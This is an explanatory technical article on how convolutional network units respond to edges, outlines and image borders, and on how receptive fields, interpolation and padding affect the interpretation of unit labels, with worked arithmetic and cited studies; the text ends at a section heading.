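# How Convolutional Networks Respond to Edges and Object Boundaries, and What This Means for Interpreting Their Features

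## Edges, outlines and the features of a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns to process images from examples. People train CNNs to classify photographs, find objects in them and mark which pixels belong to which object. A photograph enters the network as grids of brightness values, and each layer computes new grids from the ones it receives. Training adjusts the network's weights, often many millions of numbers, until the final answers are mostly correct. Programmers don't choose what the intermediate grids represent, so anyone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers has to find out after training what the values in those grids respond to.

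Researchers usually name a part of a network after the pictures it responds to, such as a "dog face detector" or a "keyboard detector". But CNNs also respond strongly wherever brightness, colour or texture changes, and such changes surround almost every visible object. Some of the apparent response to a keyboard may therefore lie along its outline, and some on the desk just outside it. Whether the name still fits depends on how the network computes its responses and on what people mean by "detect".

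### How a layer computes its responses

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the network's basic operation, convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, slides across the input. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. That sum is the filter's response at that position, and the responses at all positions form a grid called the feature map. A colour photograph enters the network as three grids (red, green and blue), so a filter in the first layer has a separate set of weights for each, and the network adds the three results together. A layer has many filters and produces one feature map per filter. The next layer takes all of these maps as its input.

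A unit, also called a channel, is one filter together with its feature map. A filter uses the same weights at every location, so the network does not have to learn to recognise cats separately in each corner of the image (textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks*). Some authors use "unit" more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses it for any single number that the network computes from its input, including a weighted combination of several channels, known as a direction.

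Two steps usually follow the convolution. The rectifier, or ReLU, computes max(x, 0), which replaces negative responses with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Pooling then shrinks the map by sliding a window over it and keeping either the largest value in each window (max pooling) or the average. In the network described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014), the first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. After pooling, each of the 96 feature maps is 55 by 55. Later layers repeat these steps on the smaller maps, so each response depends on a larger region of the image, called its receptive field.

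### One filter worked by hand

In a simple example, the image is a single row of eight pixels. The first four are dark background (0) and the last four are a bright object (1). The filter, [-1, 0, 1], is three pixels wide, so it fits into the row in 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 positions, centred on pixels 2 to 7.

When the filter is centred on pixel 3, it covers three zeros and the response is 0. At pixel 4, the last background pixel, it covers 0, 0, 1 and the response is (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1. At pixel 5, the first object pixel, it covers 0, 1, 1 and the response is also 1. At pixel 6, it covers three ones and the response is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The table gives the responses along the whole row, with two other filters for comparison.

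| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [-1, 0, 1] | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| [-0.5, 1, -0.5], after ReLU | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| [1/3, 1/3, 1/3] | – | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | – |

The weights of the filter [-1, 0, 1] add up to zero, so it outputs zero in any region of uniform brightness, including the object's interior. Half of its response to the object falls on a background pixel. Max pooling over pairs of positions (2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7) turns the six responses into 0, 1, 0. The remaining response covers both the last background pixel and the first object pixel, and a later layer that receives only this map has no information about which of the two it came from.

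The direction of the change matters as well. Where a bright object ends and the dark background resumes, the same filter gives −1, which the ReLU cuts to zero. So this unit marks the left side of a bright object and misses the right side. To catch both, the network needs a second filter with the signs reversed and a later layer that adds the two maps. (In signal processing, convolution flips the kernel before sliding it, which would reverse the signs here. Dumoulin and Visin note that the difference stops mattering once the network learns its own weights.)

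The other two rows show that selectivity for edges and spilling over an object's outline are easily confused, but neither implies the other. The filter [-0.5, 1, -0.5] responds only at the edge, and after the ReLU its response lies entirely on the object. The averaging filter [1/3, 1/3, 1/3] has no preference for edges and responds most strongly in the flat interior, but its response spills onto the last background pixel.

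### Edges and object boundaries

In the eight-pixel image, the only edge is also the outline of the object. This is rarely true of photographs. *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) defines a boundary as a contour where the pixels on one side belong to a different object or surface from those on the other. An edge is an abrupt change in some low-level quantity such as brightness or colour. A zebra's stripes and the shadow of a fence on a lawn contain many edges that bound no object. Conversely, two textured surfaces of similar average brightness can meet at a boundary that has hardly any brightness edge. The paper reports that the Canny detector, a classic edge-finding program, "fires wildly inside textured regions" and misses boundaries between textures.

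An edge also doesn't show which side of it is the object. Fowlkes, Martin and Malik (2007), in *Local figure–ground cues are valid for natural images*, had people mark the figure side of contours in a large set of natural images. Regions on the figure side tended to be smaller, more convex and lower in the picture. A program can therefore use the shape of a contour to pick the figure side more accurately than chance, but it needs more information than the step in brightness that [-1, 0, 1] measures.

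### What it means for a unit to "detect" something

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) made early and influential use of the term "object detector". Its network learned only to recognise scenes, with no labels for objects, but units inside it came to respond to particular objects. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the kind of test behind the name. Researchers collect the 60 images that excite a unit most, ask people what the critical patches show, and call the unit an object detector if more than 75% of the patches show the same thing.

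This tests only the images that activate the unit most strongly. A unit could pass while failing to respond to most lamps and responding moderately to many other things. Gale and colleagues checked for this in AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier. They found that even the most selective units failed to respond to many images of their supposed object, or responded to many images of other things, or both. They concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their definition of "detector" is strict, and much current work uses a looser one. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms a unit's label when at least 80% of images of the named thing activate it. Its "snowy_mountain" unit responds to 95% of images of snowy mountains and also to 52.57% of images that show something else.

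Most of these tests rely on the criterion that a unit represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept, which Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) state directly in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a good description should specify both which inputs activate the unit and which do not. Their example has six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a unit that responds to the first three. If the score is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, "animal" does as well as "pet". If it is the share of fitting pictures that activate the unit, "dog" does as well as "pet". Only a score that penalises both kinds of error picks out "pet". One such score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit,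 divided by the number that do at least one of these. Of the 18 scoring methods they tested, five passed their checks against descriptions that are too narrow or too broad.

Even with a good score of this kind, we may not be able to tell whether a unit responds to a whole object or only to its outline. Yan and colleagues note that researchers often reduce a unit's feature map to its average or maximum for each image before comparing it with a concept. A unit that responds across an entire dog can then get the same score as one that responds only along the line of its back.

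Keeping the map and comparing it with the object pixel by pixel is better, but the eight-pixel example shows that this still leaves much room for error. The filter [-1, 0, 1] is active on pixels 4 and 5, and the object occupies pixels 5 to 8. They share one pixel out of five, an IoU of 0.2. The background occupies pixels 1 to 4, and its IoU with the same response is also 0.2. Gale and colleagues report that Network Dissection, a widely used labelling method, calls a filter a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. The filter in our example exceeds that threshold for both the object and the background. Over many photographs, it would probably be labelled with the object's name, since backgrounds vary more than objects do, even though it never responded to the object's interior.

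Something like this seems to happen in trained networks. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* catalogues units in an image classifier from Google. It mentions some that look like boundary or curve detectors but that Network Dissection links weakly to objects, often ones that such an early layer could hardly recognise. The best-matching label for one unit is "cat", but the unit appears to respond to whiskers pointing left.

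Looking at more example images does not always show what a unit responds to, because objects appear with their outlines and usual surroundings. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a unit in the same classifier whose strongest images include many clocks. Their experiments indicate that it responds to the curves in clocks, though a reader could easily name it a clock detector from those images. Zeiler and Fergus found a unit in the fifth layer of their network whose top images seemed to have little in common. When they traced the response back to the pixels, they found that it followed the grass behind the objects. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew two names for one unit from its most activating images, "Curly Dense Coat" and "Small Round Beards". When they tested the names, the unit's activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26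 for the beards.

A unit's response along an object's outline is also hard to interpret, because it fits at least three descriptions. The unit may represent the object but be most active at its edge. It may represent a contour of a certain shape, regardless of what the contour encloses. Or it may represent the contrast between the object and its background, in which case its response depends as much on the background as on the object. All three descriptions predict roughly the same activation map on ordinary photographs.

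Changing the image can show whether a filter responds to differences in brightness or represents an object. If the background in the eight-pixel row becomes as bright as the object, the filter [-1, 0, 1] gives zero although the object is still there, so it does not represent the object. If a bright line one pixel wide replaces the object, the filter still responds, on the background pixel to the left of the line. The arithmetic makes this obvious for a filter with three weights, but a unit many layers deep combines thousands of such responses, and only experiments can show which description fits it.

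Even when a unit is named correctly, the network may not rely on it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews experiments in which researchers delete units one at a time and measure the loss in accuracy. A unit's selectivity for one class was a poor indicator of how much the network depended on it.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that CNNs "see edges" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

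*Units are selective for edges.* This claim is supported if a unit's weights roughly cancel over a flat patch and the unit responds strongly to an edge in a given direction, whatever colours meet there. It is weakened if the unit keeps responding in flat interiors or follows one particular colour. The colour condition is hard to meet. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) trained a single unit to tell diagonal edges in random colours from random noise, and after 1,000 updates it was right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. If a unit's weights cancel over flat patches of every colour, swapping the two colours at an edge reverses the sign of the weighted sum, so a unit that responds to a red-to-green edge gives a negative sum for green-to-red. A small network with three filters in its first layer reached 99.9%. In VGG-16, a standard image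 classifier, the best unit in the first layer reached about 56%, and the best in the third layer between 87% and 98% depending on the angle. The VGG-16 figures are upper bounds because Le and Kayal chose each unit's threshold on the test data. The noise patches also contain many small changes, so a unit that fails this test may still respond well to plain steps in brightness.

*When people say that a unit detects an object, they count its edge responses as part of that object feature.* This claim is partly about networks and partly about the people who label them. It gains support if a unit's score for "dog" drops when the pixels along the outline are excluded, or if the unit responds to a dog's bare outline but not to a chair's. If the score stays high with the outline hidden, the unit was responding to the interior. If the unit responds equally to every outline, it is a mislabeled edge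 unit.

*The responses cover pixels beyond the object.* This can be tested by laying the map over an exact mask of the object and looking for activity outside it, the boundary spread. A map that stops at the mask counts against the claim. To establish the claim, activity outside the mask should also disappear when the object does, because something in the background may excite the unit by itself. Methods that predate deep learning also produced this sort of spread. Martin and colleagues point out that a texture measurement taken over a window straddling a boundary matches neither surface, and that earlier texture-based methods therefore produced thin "halo-like regions along contours". The averaging filter in the table spreads for a similar reason, although it has no preference for edges, so a halo around an object does not by itself show that the unit responds to edges.

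## Calculating how far a boundary response reaches

In the eight-pixel row, a filter three pixels wide could respond at most one pixel outside the object. Units in deep layers have larger receptive fields and can respond much farther from it. We can calculate the limit from the kernel sizes and strides, without looking at the trained weights.

### The receptive field of VGG-16

In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Araujo, Norris and Sim derive the width of a receptive field from two numbers per layer. One is the kernel size k. The other is the stride s, the number of positions the kernel moves between one response and the next. Counting upwards from the image, their result is:

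r(l) = r(l−1) + (k(l) − 1) × j(l−1)

j(l) = j(l−1) × s(l)

Here r(l) is the width of the receptive field at layer l, and j(l) is the distance between neighbouring positions in that layer's feature map, both in image pixels. Both equal 1 for the image. The kernel at layer l covers k(l) neighbouring positions in the map below. The first position depends on r(l−1) pixels. Each of the others sits j(l−1) pixels past the one before it, so it adds that many pixels to the width of the field.

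VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, all with kernels 3 pixels wide and a stride of 1. Max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 separates them into five groups.

| Layers | Kernel size | Distance between inputs | Pixels added per layer | Receptive field afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions 1–2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pooling | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolutions 3–4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
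| Convolutions 5–7 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Pooling | 2 | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| Convolutions 8–10 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 92 |
| Pooling | 2 | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Convolutions 11–13 | 3 | 16 | 32 | 196 |

At the last convolutional layer the receptive field is 196 pixels wide and neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. (Araujo, Norris and Sim list 212 pixels for VGG-16. Their figure includes one more pooling layer, which adds 16.)

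The field extends 98 pixels to each side of its centre, so an object can affect a position centred almost 98 pixels outside its outline. The usual input picture is 224 by 224 pixels, for which this layer's feature map has 14 by 14 positions. An object 64 pixels wide in the middle of such a picture lies at least partly inside the receptive field of every position in the map, including the corners.

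The calculation gives an upper limit on how far a response can reach, and a unit's response may stop well short of it. The filter [-0.5, 1, -0.5] from the eight-pixel example could have responded one pixel past the outline but did not. Whether a trained unit responds at a given position within the limit depends on its weights and the image.

The limit is most useful in early layers, where it's tight. After the second convolution of VGG-16, the receptive field is five pixels wide, so a response ten pixels from a dog cannot be a response to the dog, whatever label the unit has. The limit excludes nothing in the deepest layers of newer networks. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives receptive field widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,311 for Inception v3 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet v2. With a 224-pixel image, every position in ResNet-50's final map depends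 on every pixel.

### Why the practical reach is shorter

The pixels in a receptive field don't all influence the output equally. Suppose that three layers each apply the filter [1, 1, 1] to a row of pixels. Together they cover seven pixels, as *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) notes for the equivalent case in two dimensions. From left to right, the numbers of routes from these pixels through the layers to the output are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. With ten layers, the field is 21 pixels wide, and the middle pixel has 8,953 routes to the output while each outermost pixel still has one.

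Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a theory. They measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is not negligible. For n layers with equal weights, the influence approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of

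√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

pixels. With kernels of width 3, ten layers give a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels and 40 layers give 5.2. The full receptive field grows from 21 to 81 pixels over the same range. So the effective field grows with the square root of depth, and it occupies a shrinking share of the full field. *Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (2019) reaches the same shape and the same square-root growth by a separate route, in which influence diffuses outwards as it passes down through the layers.

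We can apply the formula to VGG-16 if we pretend that all its kernels have equal weights and that its pooling layers take averages. Each layer then contributes (k² − 1)/12 times the square of the distance between its inputs, and the contributions up to the last convolutional layer add up to about 700. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 26 pixels. A position centred 26 pixels outside a long straight outline would take roughly a sixth of its influence from the object's side. At 53 pixels, the share would be about 2%. The limit is 98 pixels, but the object contributes very little from that far away.

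Trained weights vary, and many are negative. Luo and colleagues left the theory of negative weights to future work, though they report that their conclusions held reasonably well in experiments with such networks. They also analyzed random weights with a mean of zero, for which the variance of the derivative has the same Gaussian shape. Edge filters may reach a little farther than the equal-weights figure, because Luo and colleagues found that a kernel has the widest effective field when all its weight is at its corners. The one-dimensional filter [-1, 0, 1] similarly has all its weight at its ends.

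Their measurements on trained networks agree with the general picture. They tested two residual networks (ResNets), in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. The first labelled the pixels of street scenes and had a receptive field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 afterwards, when it covered around 7% of the receptive field's area. The second classified images of 32 by 32 pixels and had a receptive field of 74 by 74. Its effective field also grew during training but still did not fill the image. Training can therefore enlarge the effective field, so its size in an untrained network is a poor guide to its final size.

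Two features of this measure limit what it can establish about outlines. It requires a cut-off. In their tests on depth, Luo and colleagues counted a pixel as inside the effective field if its influence was more than about 4.6% of the central pixel's, so pixels beyond the line still have some effect. And it is usually an average over many inputs. If a position lies on blank wall and a bright, high-contrast object stands near the rim of its receptive field, the object may supply most of the response even though the rim has little influence on average. (The term itself varies, too. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the whole region that can influence a unit, which is the full field here.)

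### Measuring the reach with sliding patches

A more direct way to measure the reach is to cover small parts of an image and see whether the response changes. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues did this for two networks with the AlexNet architecture, one trained on scenes and one on objects. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most strongly out of a set of 200,000. They slid an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels across each image in steps of three pixels, producing about 5,000 altered copies per image. They marked a place as important if covering it changed the activation a lot. They then centred each map on the unit's strongest response and averaged the maps.

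The table compares the calculated receptive field width with the average width measured in the scene network. The recursion above reproduces all the calculated widths.

| Layer | Calculated width (pixels) | Measured width (pixels) | Measured as share of calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 94% |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 56% |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 | 53% |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 | 46% |
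| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 37% |

The object network gave nearly the same results, with 70.3 pixels at the last pooling layer. The share falls with depth, as the theory of Luo and colleagues predicts, even though the theory concerns tiny changes to single pixels and these measurements come from replacing whole patches.

A width of 72 pixels means a reach of about 36 pixels on each side, against a calculated 97. I'd expect the true figure for boundary spread to differ somewhat from this, for reasons that pull in both directions. The patch is itself 11 pixels wide and has sharp edges of its own, so it can disturb a unit from slightly outside the region that matters. On the other hand, covering 11 pixels of a large object may change nothing if the rest of the object is enough to activate the unit. The images were also the unit's favourites, centred on its strongest response. Boundary spread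 concerns weaker responses, at positions off to the side of the object, and the experiment did not measure those separately. (Researchers also use patches of this kind to test what a unit represents, which is a different question from how far it reaches.)

### Networks with larger kernels

These measurements come from networks with mostly small kernels, but since 2022 some designers have moved to much larger ones. *WBMM* (2026) traces the growth from 7 by 7 in ConvNeXt to 31 by 31 in RepLKNet, 51 by 51 in SLaK and 101 by 101 in PeLK. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), which introduced RepLKNet, examined whether large kernels could close the performance gap between large CNNs and vision transformers.

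Both formulas show why kernel size should matter for boundary spread. Where neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, a kernel of width 3 adds 32 pixels to the receptive field and a kernel of width 31 adds 480, more than twice the width of a standard picture. A large kernel also has a greater practical reach than a stack of small ones with the same receptive field. With equal weights, fifteen layers of width 3 have a standard deviation of 3.2 positions, against 8.9 for one layer of width 31. Matching that standard deviation would take 120 layers of width 3.

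*PeLK* (2024) took 50 validation images, enlarged them to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and added up how much each pixel contributed to the central position of the last feature map. The pixels with a high contribution covered a much larger area than in earlier large-kernel networks, and *PeLK* attributes its network's strong performance to this. The paper's own tests suggest that the benefit has a limit, since raising the largest kernel size from 101 to 151 lowered accuracy on 224-pixel images from 81.6% to 81.2%.

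The shape of the field changes as well. Wang and Xi (*UniConvNet*, 2025) compared heat maps for four networks. ResNet-101, which stacks small kernels, had a small field that faded smoothly from the centre. SLaK and UniRepLKNet had wide fields that faded unevenly. Some pixels in odd positions had a strong influence, or pixels at different distances had similar influence. Wang and Xi designed their own network, with kernels of 7, 9 and 11, to get a wide field that still fades smoothly.

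So the finding that an object's influence falls off like a bell curve applies to stacks of small kernels, and I would not assume it holds for a large-kernel network without measuring. Heat maps like these are good enough to rank networks by reach, but they don't give a distance in pixels to compare with the 150 of Luo and colleagues or the 72 of the sliding-patch experiment. Neither method separates responses to an outline from responses to anything else nearby.

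### Blur from enlarging the map

Part of the spread in a concept map may come from enlarging the map rather than from the network. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces a 14 by 14 grid of numbers, which has to be enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels to lay it over a photograph. Each number then belongs to a cell of 16 by 16 pixels. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which places each number at the centre of its cell and fills the pixels between centres with a gradual transition.

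We can calculate the effect on an outline inside a cell using one row of the picture. The fourth cell covers pixels 49 to 64, and the fifth covers 65 to 80. An object begins at pixel 71 and continues to the right, so the fifth cell contains six background pixels followed by ten object pixels. We assume that each position responds only to what is inside its own cell, which keeps the network's own reach out of the calculation. The table shows the enlarged map for two such units. One responds fully if its cell contains any part of the object. The other responds in proportion to the share of the cell that the object fills, so its response in the fifth cell is 10/16 = 0.625.

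| Pixel | 56 | 57 | 64 | 65 | 70 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds to any overlap | 0 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds to share of cell | 0 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |

In both cases the enlarged map is above zero on 14 background pixels, from 57 to 70. Six of them are in the same cell as the outline, so a grid this coarse could not separate them from the object. The other eight are in the fourth cell, which contains no part of the object and had a response of exactly zero, so their colour comes only from interpolation. If only the last pixel of the fifth cell belonged to the object, the spread would be 23 pixels.

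How far the response reaches depends heavily on the threshold we apply to the map. If we keep only pixels with a value of at least 0.5, the first unit marks six background pixels and the second marks one. For a straight outline like this, if a unit responds to the share of its cell that is filled, the edge of the kept region is never more than about a pixel and a half from the true outline, wherever in the cell the outline falls. So a coarse grid does not have to produce a wide halo, but it does when units respond fully to a partly filled cell. Max pooling pushes networks toward this kind of response because it keeps only the largest values.

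The blur affects small objects most. If a button eight pixels wide lies inside a single cell, interpolation spreads the response into a triangular peak 32 pixels wide. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that interpolation also enlarges the receptive field, because an interpolated value can depend on several positions. In VGG-16, a coloured pixel in the enlarged map can lie up to 113 pixels from the object that caused it, compared with a limit of 98 for the centre of a position.

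These distances matter when researchers score a concept map against an exact object mask, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke do in *Probing the Probes* (2025) for simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Researchers can first draw the map as plain squares, and any halo that disappears came from the interpolation. They can also check how the program lines up the map's cells with the picture's pixels. Some programs place the centres of the outermost cells on the outermost pixels, which stretches the map and shifts it by up to 7.5 pixels near the picture's border.

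### The frame as an extra edge

A network can also respond to the border of the picture as if it were an edge. The table for the eight-pixel example had no value at either end, where the filter did not fit. Designers usually avoid this gap with zero padding, which surrounds the picture and every later feature map with zeros. If a row contains only ones, the filter [-1, 0, 1] should give zero everywhere. With padding, it covers 0, 1, 1 at the first pixel and gives 1, and at the last pixel it gives −1.

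This effect spreads inwards with depth, as it does for an object's outline. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, only the central four of the 14 by 14 positions have receptive fields wholly inside a 224 by 224 pixel picture. For a corner position, real pixels fill 29% of the field and padding fills the rest. Most of this padding has little influence, for the reasons given above, but the network can learn to use it.

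In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether networks encode position. They froze two trained classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small convolutional layer to turn their feature maps into a horizontal ramp, dark at one side of the picture and bright at the other. Nothing in the photographs indicates such a ramp, so the layer can succeed only if the feature maps contain information about position. The correlation between the output and the true ramp was 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.012 when the layer worked directly from the photographs. For plain white pictures, which have no edges except the frame, the correlations were 0.873 and 0.994.

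The information also increased with depth, from a correlation of 0.101 for VGG-16's first group of layers to 0.657 for its fifth. We would expect this if the information starts at the frame and spreads inwards as receptive fields grow. Padding clearly matters, since removing it from the trained VGG-16 lowered the overall correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. Some of that drop may reflect damage to a network that had learned with padding.

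Padding may not be the only source of position information. In a follow-up, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, claim that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding". Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found almost the opposite. They trained small networks to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training pictures, one arrangement always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. They tested the networks on one set of pictures with the same heights and another with the heights swapped. A network that did not use height would do equally well on both. When the heights were swapped, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 8.4% with ordinary zero padding, and from 100% to 0.2% with no padding.

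They explain this by counting how many of a filter's weights are applied to each pixel. Without padding, a filter three pixels wide can cover the first pixel of a row from only one position, so only one of its three weights is applied to that pixel. With one zero on each side, two weights are. A network can use this difference by learning a filter that detects a pattern near one side of the picture but misses it near the other. With two zeros on each side, all three weights are applied to every pixel, and the networks scored 89.7% on both test sets. The backgrounds were black, so the zeros created no step in brightness at the border, and the result shows that unequal coverage is enough to reveal position. I find this account more convincing than the claim that padding is necessary, and it fits the 0.381 that remained when Islam, Jia and Bruce removed the padding from VGG-16. The false edge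 along the frame is a separate effect, and fuller padding does not remove it.

Kayhan and van Gemert also measured how far the frame's influence extends inwards. They placed small photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square, added a black border of increasing width, and tested whether networks could identify the corner. ResNet-18 still could with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a 224-pixel picture is more than 112 pixels from the frame, so the effect can cover the whole picture. Position information survives even when a network reduces each feature map to a single average, because, according to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), different channels carry information about different positions.

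Responses to the image border can also mislead anyone naming units. Kayhan and van Gemert note that photographers tend to put sofas near the bottom of the picture and sky near the top. A unit that responds to sofas may therefore be responding partly to the lower edge of the frame, and a band of activity along the border of a concept map may be unrelated to any object. Moving the sofa to another part of the picture, or extending the scene with real pixels so that the frame is farther away, would help separate the response to the object from the response to the frame.

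## Edge and boundary detectors found in trained weights

A unit's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. Researchers can look at the unit's weights to find out which patterns activate it and why. This is easy in the first layer, where each weight applies to the red, green or blue value of a pixel. In later layers, each weight connects one unit to another, so interpreting it requires knowing what the earlier unit responds to.

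Researchers at OpenAI studied this problem in InceptionV1, Google's image classifier, and published the results in 2020 and 2021 as a series of articles called Circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes their bottom-up approach. They first established what individual units respond to, then read the weights between those units as the steps of a small algorithm, which they called a circuit. A map of a unit's activity shows only that the unit is active along an outline, while a circuit can explain why.

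### Drawing what activates a unit

Zeiler and Fergus traced responses back to the pixels with an earlier method they called deconvolution. After the network processes a photograph as usual, the program keeps a single response from one unit, sets every other response in that layer to zero and sends the remaining number back towards the image. At a convolution, it multiplies the number by the filter's weights and writes the products onto the positions that the filter had covered. At a ReLU, it replaces negative values with zero. Max pooling normally discards the position of the largest value, so the network records that position on the way forward and the program puts the value back there.

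In the eight-pixel example, sending back the response of 1 at pixel 4 puts −1, 0 and 1 on pixels 3, 4 and 5, which is a dark-to-bright edge. The rest of the object does not appear. Any object that gave the same response would produce the same picture, because with one layer the picture is the filter multiplied by the response. In deeper layers, the photograph also affects the picture through the recorded pooling positions. A clean outline in a deconvolution picture may therefore come partly from the filters rather than the photograph.

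The Circuits researchers relied mainly on feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise rather than a photograph and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one unit's response. For the filter [-1, 0, 1], it would drive the left pixel to black and the right pixel to white, and leave the middle pixel at its random value because that weight is zero. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), one of the Circuits articles, points out that this establishes a causal link, since each change to the noise was made because it increased the unit's response.

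A visualisation shows the pattern that activates a unit most strongly, which may look unlike anything in a photograph. It can also miss a second pattern that activates the unit almost as strongly. To find such patterns, researchers can generate several images at once and reward differences between them. They also compare the visualisations with photographs that activate the unit.

Photographs that activate a unit and visualisations of its preferred input can complement each other. In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah discusses a unit whose most activating photographs show dog heads. Judging from the photographs alone, the unit could be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. The visualisation contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that the unit detects dog heads.

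### The first five layers of InceptionV1

The group sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families of similar units. The table lists some of these families. The receptive field widths come from the recursion in the previous section, applied to the largest kernel in each layer.

| Layer | Units | Widest receptive field (pixels) | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 | Oriented filters and colour contrast (together about 85%) |
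| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | Complex Gabor units, colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 | High-low frequency detectors (15 units), early curves, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 480 | 91 | Object boundaries, curves (10 units), spirals, fur, early heads |

Most units in the first layer (85%, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed) are Gabor filters or colour-contrast units. A Gabor filter has parallel bands of positive and negative weights that fade towards its border, so it responds to an edge or stripe at one angle. A colour-contrast unit responds where one colour meets another. InceptionV1's versions of these units are less tidy than those in other networks, possibly because its training method gave the early layers a weak signal.

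Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, just as detecting both sides of a bright object required both [-1, 0, 1] and its opposite. The second layer combines them in complex Gabor units, which receive positive weights from several first-layer filters at similar angles, including filters with opposite signs. These units respond to an edge whichever side is brighter, and they tolerate small changes in its position. Because the kernels in this layer are only one position wide, a complex Gabor unit can only combine responses at the same place and can't arrange edges into a shape.

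The third layer has kernels three positions wide, and its units begin to respond to simple shapes. About a quarter of them respond more strongly to a single long line than to the repeating stripes of a Gabor pattern. Others respond to tiny curves or corners, and one responds to very small circles. These shape-selective units also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape, such as a short curve that touches the preferred line. Many other units in this layer respond to textures, and a handful respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field.

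Units that detect small circles, eyes and triangles appear in the layer mixed3a. Calling some of them triangle units can be misleading. They do respond to triangles, but later layers often seem to use them to detect several edges at once, or combine them with other units to find convex boundaries.

In mixed3b, some units respond to boundaries between objects. Their visualisations look like those of ordinary edge or curve units, but their weights combine several cues, including edges, changes of colour and changes of texture. They mostly respond to a change regardless of its direction. These units come much closer to detecting boundaries in Martin and colleagues' sense than anything in the first layer does, though mixed3b also contains units that respond to plain patches of colour surrounded by another colour.

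The researchers describe the families as ad hoc. They think some reflect real divisions in the network, while others are mainly convenient, and they spent only a few minutes on many of the individual units. The table is best read as a guide to what exists in these layers, with approximate counts. The researchers studied two families much more closely.

### Fine texture on one side, smooth surface on the other

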